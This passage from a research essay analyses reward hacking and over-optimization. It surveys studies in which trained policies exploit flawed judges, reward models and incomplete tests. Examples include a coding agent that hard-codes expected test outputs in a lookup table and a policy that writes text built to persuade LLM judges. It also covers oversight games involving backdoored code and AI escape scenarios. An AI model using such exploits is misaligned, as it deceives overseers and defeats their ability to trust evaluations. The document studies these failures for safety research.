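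Gao and colleagues found that the gold score falls under enough optimization, which light tails alone don't explain. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that errors depend on value. In one of their examples, the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of value, but they are large for middling drafts and absent for very good or very bad ones. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling drafts, so however strict the selection, the winner is never much better than the best of these. The paper puts the winner's value at average in the limit, but by my calculation it ends up at the top of the middling range, because a better middling draft needs a smaller error to reach the same score. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term Extremal Goodhart for cases where selection moves into a region where the score and the goal are related differently. In this example,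 that region consists of ordinary-looking drafts that the human model happens to misjudge.

If the tail of the error is heaviest for the worst options, the outcome can be worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors have the same mean and variance at every level of value, but the expected value of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets stricter. The weight of the tail isn't enough to predict the outcome either. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where large errors occur with low values and a lighter tail makes the value fall faster.

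Ruth's highest mark is ten, so she can't overrate a plan by a million points. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents their catastrophic case. A search can still do ordinary damage, because it will pick a bad plan that scores ten over a good one that scores nine.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance which of these situations a general-purpose AI is in, because nobody can write down the true goal and so measure the tail of the error. They conclude that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default and that developers should limit optimization on principle. The uncertainty is real, but it doesn't by itself make harm probable. For that, they rely on their view that errors can grow in any of the many directions that the score leaves unconstrained. The theorems don't establish this claim about how errors are likely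 to behave, because they take the shape of the errors as given.

### How much optimization the data can support

The spread of the errors depends on how much data the human model learned from. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit that covers both data and optimization. Aouad and colleagues consider $M$ comparisons, each of which records which of two answers somebody preferred, and a budget of $K$ nats of KL divergence from the starting policy. The values of the answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. The average gain in value over the starting policy is then at most about

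$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K, \log(pM))},$$

so performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

The limit from $K$ holds even with a perfect evaluator. If the starting policy doesn't favor better answers, moving it by $K$ nats gains at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.6 nats. The maximum gain at that divergence is 2.7 standard deviations, and the actual gain with no evaluator error is 2.51.

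The limit from $M$ holds even with unlimited optimization. At most $2M$ different answers appear in $M$ comparisons. In this model the data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer that was never compared is no better than choosing at random. Even an optimal search can do no better than the best of the roughly $2pM$ compared answers that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows like $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so having little data limits the gain in the same way as searching through few drafts.

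Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting $K$ to about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimization. If Ruth had made 300 comparisons, all relevant to the shop move, the budget would be 5.7 nats, about the divergence of best-of-800. If only a tenth were relevant, it would be 3.4 nats, or about best-of-80. These figures are rough because the theory doesn't fix the constants precisely.

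The test of the law used reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold standard, labelled the comparisons. The test measured the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach with each trained model. For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than the square-root curve when the labels were noisy. The results support the claim that more data helps very slowly. Using 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. But for the smallest model, the results don't show whether the square root belongs in the law.

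In the model, a comparison carries no information about similar answers, whereas a real reward model generalizes from the plans Ruth rated to similar plans. The model puts a limit on the best achievable gain but doesn't describe how far performance falls if developers go past the peak. A single fixed language model wrote all the answers in the experiments, so the law doesn't show what happens when the agent becomes more capable.

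### Errors the agent never reaches

An error raises the agent's score only if the agent writes something that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on maths problems, with other language models as judges. One judge accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems. When the researchers trained an ordinary policy against that judge, only 5 of its 76,800 samples were absurd answers of this kind, counting all 14 known patterns, and it never learned to exploit the judge.

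Another run used a judge built to accept any answer written without the box that normally marks a final answer. The policy began to exploit this judge at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples.

Lyu and colleagues predict which flaw a policy will exploit first from its exposure, the number of answers per training step that are expected to trigger the flaw and be accepted:

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times (\text{how often the policy writes it}) \times (\text{how often the judge accepts it}),$$

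where 256 is the number of answers sampled at each step. To vary the first factor, they added the 14 patterns at different rates to the examples on which they fine-tuned the policy before training it against a judge. In their 36 main runs, the policy exploited a judge 12 times. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 cases, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off. In the run with 5 such answers in 76,800, the exposure would have been below 0.02 even if the judge had accepted all of them.

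A more direct test compared two patterns, one that a judge accepted more often and one that the policy wrote more often. The judge accepted a bare claim that an "advanced algorithm" had confirmed the answer on 61% of problems, and a vague promise of a proof on 90%. The policy wrote the claim about 2% of the time and the promise about 0.5% of the time. In both runs it exploited the claim first, and in one of them the promise later took over. Exposure thus predicts where exploitation starts, but longer training can still move the policy to a flaw that the judge accepts more often.

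Exploitation also happened only on hard problems, although the judges accepted the patterns equally often on easy ones. The training method compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, so an exploit gains little when most of those are accepted anyway. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. This supports the idea that an agent gains less from exploits when it can score well without them, though the hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources.

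All this evidence comes from one small policy and covers only patterns that researchers already knew about. A larger policy might write things that no one thought to check for.

### What N leaves out

In the optimizer's-curse formulas, $N$ is the number of drafts, so it measures the amount of search, not intelligence. A larger $N$ can represent an assistant that searches more efficiently, but not one that writes different drafts.

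Suppose a stronger assistant's drafts are worth one point more on average than a weaker one's, but are also harder to judge, so that $s$ rises from 1 to 2. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts is then worth 2.12 instead of 1.77, even though the error in its score grows from 1.77 to 4.49. Without the better average, it would be worth only 1.12. Whether Ruth gains from a more capable assistant depends on how quickly its plans improve compared with how quickly they become hard to score, and the formulas don't give either rate.

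A stronger assistant may also write plans unlike any that Ruth has rated, and on those plans the errors may no longer be normally distributed or independent of value. Its drafts may contain flaws that a weaker assistant would almost never produce, which raises their exposure even if $N$ stays the same.

The formulas also assume that errors arise by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant call it Adversarial Goodhart when an agent with goals of its own causes the measure to fail, for example by choosing its actions knowing how they will be measured. An assistant that knows about the human model's blind spot for gas inspections can exploit it even if it writes only one draft. The formula predicts no error in that case, because $m$ is zero when $N = 1$.

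## Experiments that change the size of the agent or the evaluator

Researchers can train agents of several sizes against the same evaluator and observe how fast the outputs improve and how fast they become harder to score. Two early experiments of this kind seemed to give conflicting results.

### Two early results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated environments, using nine hand-written scoring formulas that each missed part of the true goal. In a traffic simulation, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the formula rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped on the ramp, because a merging car slows down the many cars already on the highway. This raised the average speed but made the average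 commute longer, because the agent's car was stuck.

The study varied four kinds of capability: network size, training time, how finely the agent could control its actions, and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. Under five of the nine formulas, the true reward fell as capability rose. In four of those cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability, as it did with the stopped car. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, and it can make it hard to predict what larger agents will do by testing small ones. In one Atari case, however, more capability helped.

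These formulas are cruder than a human model. A formula for average speed gives too little weight to the stuck car in every situation, whereas a model trained on Ruth's ratings would probably rate most ordinary plans roughly correctly. Longer training also adds optimization pressure, so comparisons that vary training time don't isolate the effect of the agent's ability.

Gao and colleagues used learned evaluators instead, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. They found that the gold score follows a simple curve in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

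$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gold score, measured from its starting value, $\alpha$ reflects the gain from optimization, and $\beta$ reflects the damage. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 drafts. Halving $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and quadruple the divergence where it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

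As the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $\beta$ shrank smoothly, so a larger evaluator can take more optimization before the gold score falls. Policy size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with only 12 million. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the difference between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues had thought that the larger policy might overoptimize substantially faster.

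Both policies were at least 100 times as large as the evaluator, so perhaps even the smaller one could already find every error worth exploiting. But a repeat with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, larger than one policy and smaller than the other, gave similar results. Whether the policy was larger than the evaluator therefore seems to have made little difference.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can. Their footnote about contradictory internal findings concerns how much data reward models of different sizes need before they do better than chance. Wang misreads it as referring to the policy-size result.

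### Varying the judge and the policy separately

Some training methods have no separate evaluator to vary. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The change in the policy's own probabilities serves as the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two similar methods. A model with 1 billion parameters showed overoptimization almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. The smaller models also relied more on an answer's length. Because the agent and the evaluator are the same network here, the larger agent also had a larger evaluator, so the result is not clear evidence against the objection.

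Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, kept the judge separate and varied its size independently of the policy's. The task was writing short stories, and all the models came from Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models. As the gold standard, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels.

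In each round of training, the policy writes two stories for every prompt and the judge compares them in both orders. DPO then shifts the policy toward the preferred stories, and the policy writes new stories for the next round. The main runs lasted about 460 steps. Every ten steps, Raychev and colleagues sampled stories from the policy. They used the gold model's comparisons between these samples to calculate an Elo rating for each stage of training.

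Answer-only judges gave their verdicts immediately, while thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate the gold verdicts, and the thinking judges were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right verdict. Differences between the two kinds could therefore come from the training method rather than the reasoning.

With a judge of 4 billion parameters (4B), the results by policy size were:

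| Policy size | When the gold rating peaks under a thinking judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at its peak, in Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | near the end of the run | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | near the end of the run | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | around step 320 | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 8B | around step 130 | 302 (158 to 573) |

Under the thinking judge, the gold ratings of larger policies started to decline earlier, as the objection predicts. The 4B policy showed the usual pattern of reward hacking after its peak. Between steps 320 and 460, its gold rating fell from 803 to 502 while the rating from its own judge kept rising. But the 8B policy, the largest of the four, still had the highest peak. Developers who stopped each run at its peak would have preferred the 8B policy, although they would have needed the gold ratings to know when to stop.

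Larger policies did better under the answer-only judge. The 8B policy peaked at step 450, close to the end of training, and got the highest gold rating of any configuration in the study. The answer-only judge's lead in the table also grows with policy size, so the choice of judge seems to matter more for larger policies. The intervals are wide, and they cover only uncertainty about the recorded comparisons. Each setting had one training run, so it is unknown how much a repeat would differ.

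On fixed pairs of human-written stories, thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size. Yet policies trained with answer-only judges peaked higher in seven of the eight matched comparisons. One 4B thinking judge also produced a better policy partway through its own training, at 79.2% accuracy, than it did later, at 82.3%. So a human model could predict Ruth's ratings of existing plans better than another model does and still be worse to train against.

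Larger judges helped too, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4B policy and an answer-only judge, the average gold rating over the best five stages of training was 1467 for a 4B judge, 1513 for an 8B judge and 1630 for a 14B judge. Thinking judges improved less consistently with size, and the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one (1488 against 1437).

Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 16 configurations. With answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size is associated with a gain of 176 Elo points, enough to win about 73% of comparisons, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. With thinking judges, the gains are 119 and 116 points, respectively. Because the formula has six coefficients fitted to so few configurations, these numbers should be read as a summary of this experiment rather than a general law.

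The best way to divide parameters between the policy and the judge also depended on the kind of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge did better than a 4B policy and an 8B judge, but the reverse was true with thinking judges.

Other studies suggest limits to what a larger evaluator can do. *RANGER* (2026) describes an agent that learns to retrieve information from graphs, using a language model's scores as its reward. Shrinking the scoring model from 24 billion parameters to 8 billion lowered quality below that of a baseline method, but enlarging it to 128 billion brought only a marginal gain. The smallest scoring model also gave the highest scores. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one hacked. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most kinds of hack than several smaller models, including one with 3 billion. The eight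 models came from different families, so how a reward model is built and trained can matter more than its size.

### When the gold standard makes the same mistakes

Raychev and colleagues interpret their gold ratings cautiously, because the gold model learned from people's votes on stories and nobody checked whether it stays reliable on stories that a policy has spent hundreds of steps optimizing. One reason to worry is that in the run with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line.

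The gold model is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, and all the judges were trained on its verdicts, so the gold ratings may miss errors that the answer-only judges share with it. As a partial check, Raychev and colleagues had a different, 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare stories by 4B policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It picked the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm that judge's advantage. The check didn't compare policies of different sizes, so the finding that larger policies did better still depends on the gold model.

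Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where policies fooled the gold standard. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and they trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. Judges that didn't reason before scoring led to ordinary reward hacking, in which the judge's scores rose while the gold standard's fell. Larger judges of this kind delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that got very high scores from the gold standard.

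Liu and colleagues then read the policies' outputs and found that the policies had learned a systematic way to mislead language models that act as judges. It worked on gpt-oss-120b and on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several of the strongest models. An agent can therefore exploit an evaluator much more capable than itself. Anyone who looked only at the gold scores would have concluded that the policy had become an excellent writer.

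This is also a reason for caution about either study's ranking of judges. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges did better, while Raychev and colleagues found that they usually did worse. One difference is that Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges on the gold model's own written reasoning, which proved essential, while Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges had no such reasoning to learn from. But in both studies, the kind of judge that did better was the kind that worked like the gold model, which reasoned before answering in Liu and colleagues' study and answered immediately in Raychev and colleagues' study. Shared errors could produce this pattern, although neither study tests that explanation.

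### Learning what the tests miss

Programming tasks avoid some of this trouble because a fuller set of tests can serve as the gold standard. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to solve programming problems, using incomplete tests as the evaluator. The tests had three known weaknesses, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

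At the end of training, hacks made up 8% of the programs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% from one with 7 billion and 65% from one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, but the figures fit a steady rise just as well. The hack rate rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling of model size between the two smaller models and by 17 between the two larger ones. Three sizes are too few to show whether the rate changes suddenly somewhere in between.

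To measure what the models knew about the tests, Beigi and colleagues also showed each model a fixed set of hacks. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether limited tests would accept it, and how it could pass while being wrong. The smallest model gave clear assessments on all three points for 10% of the hacks, and the two larger models did so for 62% and 78%.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, this knowledge came before the hacking. The model began to assess correctness around step 27, to predict what the tests would accept around step 47, and to explain how a wrong program could pass around step 103. Sustained hacking started around step 164. The model's score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

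To check whether the knowledge mattered, Beigi and colleagues found directions in the network's internal activity that corresponded to it and removed them. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy barely changed. They also changed the tests during training. When they fixed two of the three weaknesses, the model switched to whichever one was left. When they used the complete tests, hacking nearly disappeared, but the model could still explain the weaknesses. After they brought back the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

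Of these experiments, this one comes closest to evaluation-child, the boy who studies how his mother rates plans. Larger models learned more about their evaluator and exploited it more. But the evaluator was a set of tests with a few precise holes that a model could find by trial and error over many similar problems. A human model's errors may be harder to describe and to reuse from one plan to the next.

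### Stronger coding agents with smaller gaps

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found what looks like the opposite result. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that check each feature separately, but not a second set that checks whether the features work together, as the task description requires. The reward hacking gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. The evaluator is again a set of tests, not a model of a person.

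Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar decline with size, up to 32 billion parameters, for models that answer questions about images. Its lowest hack rate, 11.9%, required both the largest model and a better-designed reward.

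However, a gap in SpecBench can occur without an exploit. In a typical failure, an agent building a database wrote separate code for each kind of query and passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces didn't work together. That may just be the best the agent could do. Since nearly every model passes the visible tests, the gap is close to the share of hidden tests that the program fails. The smaller gaps of stronger models therefore mostly show that these models write better programs.

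Deliberate exploits were rare, but one shows how selection can favour an exploit over honest work. Asked to build a compiler, the agent Codex stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the compiler because the table scored higher.

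Zhao and colleagues also gave the agents more search steps, but this didn't reliably close the gap. Adding tests of how features combine cut the gap on the database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. They conclude that richer tests help when an agent could do the work but lacked the signal, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it. The gap could also be larger on longer tasks. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

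### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement may come from whether honest work can earn full marks. A correct program in SpecBench passes every visible test, so a more capable agent can get the top score without exploiting anything. In the traffic simulation, merging properly always lowers average speed, so even an agent that drives better scores lower by merging properly than by using the exploit. Greater capability should shrink the exploit in cases like SpecBench and make it more likely in cases like the traffic simulation. Ruth's assistant could be in either position, depending on whether the human model gives its highest marks to honest plans.

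When a task is too hard, an agent may be unable to solve it honestly, even if the evaluator would reward an honest solution. Beigi and colleagues' tests also gave full marks to a correct program, but their 14-billion-parameter model never scored above about half on the complete tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models on text-based games in which researchers can verify whether a model hacked. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily as the task became harder. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that their policy exploited judges only on hard maths problems.

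The skill an exploit requires also matters. A policy of any size can write longer answers or flatter the reader, so a larger one has little advantage in finding exploits like these. This might explain why policy size made little difference to Gao and colleagues' results, although they didn't catalogue the errors their policies exploited. Passing a test with a fake object, by contrast, takes some programming knowledge, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model may write such a program too rarely for training to reinforce it.

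The length of training can also change the conclusion. If Raychev and colleagues had stopped every thinking-judge run at step 100, they would have seen no decline at any policy size. Their comparison counts training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues plotted results against KL divergence. If a larger policy moves further with each step, it would peak at an earlier step than a smaller one even if both peaked at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved less per step, but they used a different training method. Raychev and colleagues' surviving records of divergence are too incomplete to show whether their larger policies moved further per step.

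Of these evaluators, the learned reward models and story judges are the most like a human model. With them, larger policies do at least as well at their best as smaller ones, but under some judges they start to decline sooner. The largest policies tested had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems, and a phase transition like the one in the highway experiment could occur at larger sizes.

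Raychev and colleagues' comparison of policy sizes also doesn't show what causes the earlier decline. The judge stayed at 4B, so a larger policy was both more capable and further ahead of its judge. Wang separated the policy's capability from its lead over the judge by including policy-judge pairs with similar gaps at different levels of capability, though with only two policy sizes.

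## Whether the gap or the evaluator's own accuracy matters more

A larger judge makes fewer mistakes, and it is also less far behind the agent or further ahead of it. Either difference could explain why Raychev and colleagues got better stories by training against larger judges, and why Kenton and colleagues found that weakening a judge sped up reward hacking. Enlarging only the agent doesn't show which matters more either.

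Researchers have to vary both the agent's ability and the evaluator's to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose that, on some common scale, Ruth's assistant has an ability of 5 and her human model 4, while another bakery's assistant has 3 and its human model 2. The gap is 1 in both bakeries. If the gap determines how much an assistant exploits its evaluator, the two assistants should do so equally, but if the evaluator's own accuracy determines it, Ruth's should do so less. A crossed design includes comparisons like this because it trains several agents against several evaluators.

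If the gap matters more, developers would have to improve Ruth's human model every time they improve her assistant, but one good human model might serve for several generations of assistants if its own accuracy matters more.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels and colleagues give the most explicit model of how oversight depends on the abilities of the two sides. In their games, an overseer tries to stop an attacker. If the overseer's Elo rating in the game is $E_G$ and the attacker's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

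$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Engels and colleagues then relate each model's rating in a game to its general rating. The game rating is flat for models too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability until there is nothing left to learn, where it flattens again. They checked this with a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The ratings stopped rising once models had found the optimal strategy. A more capable opponent has no advantage over a player who already plays perfectly, and an evaluator that had fully mastered its task would be equally safe, however large the gap.

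On the rising part of the lines, the result depends on the gap alone only in a special case. Give the overseer a general rating of $g$ and the attacker $g + \Delta$, and let the two lines have slopes $m_G$ and $m_H$ and intercepts $a_G$ and $a_H$. The attacker's lead in the game is then

$$E_H - E_G = (a_H - a_G) + (m_H - m_G)\,g + m_H\Delta.$$

If the slopes are equal, $g$ drops out and only the gap matters. If general ability doesn't help attackers, $m_H$ is zero, so the gap drops out and only the overseer's own level matters.

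The four main games in the study have different slopes:

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of general ability on overseers | Effect on attackers | Forecast success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to vote out the secret mafia member among them | Large gain | Smaller gain | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge has to pick the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | Gain | None | 51.7% |
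| Backdoor Code | A reviewer has to spot a flaw planted in a program | Slight gain | Large gain | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor has to keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Gain | Almost none | 9.4% |

Debate and Wargames therefore fit the view that the overseer's own ability matters most. In Backdoor Code the attacker's ability matters more, because stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors escaped detection no more often than those of weaker attackers.

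The forecasts in the last column are for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each figure is the chance that oversight succeeds at every step, using the number of steps that makes this chance highest. A judge that guesses wins half its debates, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance. The general ratings of the models in the study spanned 274 points, so a forecast for a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines beyond the data.

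Engels and colleagues prompted their models to play and didn't train any attacker against its overseer. Their ratings therefore measure how well an overseer does against an opponent that has hardly searched for the overseer's weaknesses. Ruth's assistant differs because training reinforces whatever got high marks in thousands of earlier attempts.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang did train policies against their judges, testing 12 of the 16 possible pairings of two policies and eight frozen judges, with two to four runs per pairing. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and before this training they solved 33% and 61% of a held-out set of grade-school maths problems. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families of open-weight models. Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer,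 and had to assess whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no".

To compare judges that start out with different error rates, Wang first sets a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepts 80% of the policy's correct answers. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong answers that also pass. If it was $\text{FPR}_0$ before training, the fooled fraction is

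$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}.$$

The value of $h$ is 0 if the judge does no worse than at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. With the 0.5B policy, for example, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of wrong answers at first and about 86% later, so $h$ rose to about 0.8. Wang measures the pace of hacking by the step at which $h$ reaches a given level, and its depth by the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

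What Wang calls the capability gap is the judge's lead over the policy, which is the opposite of the gap in the objection. If the gap determines the pace, a larger value on Wang's scale should mean slower hacking. Before the first run that used the 3B judge's scores as the reward, Wang chose two comparisons to test this, using Qwen judges:

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps until $h$ = 0.5 | Steps until $h$ = 0.3 | Depth |
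|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 25.8 | 17.4 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 89.9 | 44.8 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37.0 | 22.5 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the policy fooled the judge sooner and more deeply when its lead over that judge was larger. In the first comparison, it was 3.5 times as fast. Part of that difference comes from using 0.5 as the threshold, because $h$ levelled off at around 0.4 under the 7B judge, and one of that judge's four runs with the 1.5B policy never reached 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the factor is 2.6. In each comparison, the judge that took longer to fool was also larger and had a higher AUC.

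The table also has two pairs with similar gaps. The 0.5B policy with the 1.5B judge has a lead of 1.76 and reached 0.3 after 14 steps, while the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge has a lead of 1.49 and took 45 steps.

Over all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the depth of hacking was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so hacking tended to be shallower when the judge was more accurate. The judge's lead correlated more weakly with depth, at −0.30, and the interval included zero. For pace, both intervals included zero.

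### Why the two explanations remain tangled

These results favour the judge's accuracy over the gap, but they don't formally separate the two. The judge's lead is the logit of its AUC minus the logit of the policy's accuracy. Among pairings with the same policy, the policy's accuracy is fixed, so ranking the judges by lead gives the same order as ranking them by AUC. Only comparisons between the two policies can separate the explanations, and for both pace and depth, the interval for the difference between the correlations extends to zero.

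The AUC, too, depends on both the judge and the policy. Wang paired four judges with both policies, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. Before any training, they also accepted more of its wrong answers. The 3B Llama judge, for instance, accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 54% of the larger one's. A more capable policy's mistakes seem harder to spot from the start. The fooled fraction leaves this out because it measures only what training adds.

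Enlarging the policy while keeping the judge fixed shrinks the judge's lead, but this mostly didn't speed up the hacking that training adds. Under three of those four judges, the 1.5B policy took longer than the 0.5B policy to reach 0.3. Under the 7B Qwen judge, it reached 0.3 slightly faster and 0.5 about twice as fast, but Wang puts little weight on the 0.5 result because that is above the level where hacking settled.

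Only one pairing had a judge smaller than the policy, with 0.6 billion parameters against 1.5 billion. It reached 0.3 at step 18, almost the same as the pairing with the 1.5B Qwen judge (step 17), which had a slightly lower AUC on the same policy's answers, so this comparison shows no sign of a gap effect. But the policy fooled the small judge sooner and more deeply than it fooled the 3B Llama judge, which had nearly the same AUC. The small judge comes from a different model family and uses a different prompt format, so something other than its size could explain either result. It also solved maths problems about as well as the policy did. No pairing has a judge clearly less capable than its policy, which is the case the objection is about.

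Wang's policies also barely improved at the task itself. Average accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings, and it fell under weak judges. The 0.5B policy dropped from 33% to 2% with the 1B OLMo judge, which by then accepted practically everything. To check whether the policies could learn from this kind of training, Wang repeated it with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judges. The 0.5B policy's gain of 2.2 points could be chance, so it might not have improved even with a perfect judge.

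### Fooling a more capable evaluator

In 11 of Wang's pairings, the policy fooled a judge at least as large as itself. Liu and colleagues report a more extreme case. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with rewards from a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring, and the policy also misled the far more capable gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Its outputs didn't do what users had asked for, and much of their text was written to persuade the judge that the output deserved a high score.

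The policy needed a long search to find this exploit. Its scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps, then quickly. By step 1,100, the training judge had scored more than a million outputs. Liu and colleagues had seen similar outputs in preliminary experiments and had already added a rule against them to the judge's instructions. They later rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to target this pattern, but the model still failed to detect it. The exploit depended on the starting model, since policies trained from two other models did less well on the public benchmark.

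Among judges that scored without reasoning, larger ones generally raised the peak and delayed hacking. But even a judge with 14 billion parameters, more than any of the policies had, didn't prevent it. Neither did a penalty on KL divergence.

An exploit may be more likely to work on other judges if it was found against a strong one. Wang showed a 3B Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge fooled the Llama judge hardly more often than usual, but those that had fooled the two stronger ones worked to some extent. This may be because a better judge blocks exploits that would work only on itself, so the ones that remain tend to work on other models too. If so, using a second model to check a good evaluator's scores would catch fewer exploits than developers might hope.

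### Weak programs that beat superhuman Go players

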